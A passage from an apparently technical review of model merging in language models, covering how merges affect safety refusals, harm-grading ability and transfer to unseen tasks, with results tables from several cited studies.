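Merging a chat model with its own base model has a similar effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on a test of toxic output fell toward the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. Merging changed how the models behaved without giving them dangerous knowledge they had lacked.

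A merged model may refuse too little because a parent had already lost its refusals before the merge. *SafeMERGE* notes that fine-tuning can erode safety training even when the data are harmless. Its method repairs this by merging in layers from a safety-trained model, but only where the fine-tuned layers have drifted from safe behaviour. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, likewise made specialist models safer by mixing in the update from safety training. Whether a merge weakens or restores refusals depends on which parents have them and how heavily each parent is weighted.

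Merging can also preserve refusals while damaging a subtler ability. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Google's Gemma 3 1B to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-point scale, and another to refuse harmful prompts. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Harm graded correctly | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
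|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusing parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |

The merged models kept nearly all of one parent's refusal behaviour but almost none of the other's grading ability. The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal (cosine 0.011), so opposing directions can't explain the loss. The refusal parent was trained on 29 times as much data as the grading parent, and its weight changes were four to five times as large in every layer.

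Choudhary and colleagues therefore retrained the refusing parent on the same amount of data as the grading parent. In the plain average, refusals dropped from 81.1% to 58.8%, but grading didn't recover (10.5%), so the difference in size evidently doesn't fully explain the loss of grading ability.

Guessing would score about 25% on a four-point scale, so these scores, like those on WNLI, are worse than chance. The original model scored 0.3%, most likely because it replied to the prompts instead of grading them, and the merged models may have gone back to doing that. If so, they could still have some ability to recognize degrees of harm. Comparing the probabilities they give to the four grades would show whether they do.

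### What a collapse implies for unseen tasks

A skill lost in merging can't help with a new task. But a heavy loss on the parents' own tasks doesn't rule out transfer, because an unseen task may depend on other parents or on something all the parents share. Yadav and colleagues measured both the loss and the transfer for their T5-large merges. The seven parents averaged 88.8% on their own tasks.

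| Model | Parents' tasks (%) | Six unseen datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 27.6 |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 30.4 |
| Fisher merging | 64.6 | 32.0 |
| RegMean | 73.2 | 36.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.3 | 32.3 |
| TIES | 76.9 | 40.4 |

Plain averaging lost 29 points on the parents' tasks but still gained almost three points on the unseen ones. Merges that kept more of the parents' performance also tended to do better on unseen tasks, the reverse of what Tam and colleagues found for new pairings of task and language. Guessing would average about 35% on these six datasets. The base model scored below that, and only two of the merges scored above it. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to give a valid answer.

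A collapse like the one in Qwen's mathematics and coding merge is different because scores also fell on general benchmarks, in which neither parent had specialized. When the damage extends to tasks unrelated to the parents' training, useful transfer is unlikely. Testing only the parents' tasks may not distinguish the two cases, but comparing the merge with the base model on a few unrelated benchmarks does.

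The predictors based on features and gradients concern only the parents' own tasks, so, like a low loss barrier, they can't show whether a merge will do well on anything new. The score from Lee and colleagues comes closest to a warning about unseen tasks because it predicts damage to general ability, but a low score means only that the merge will be about as good as the base model.
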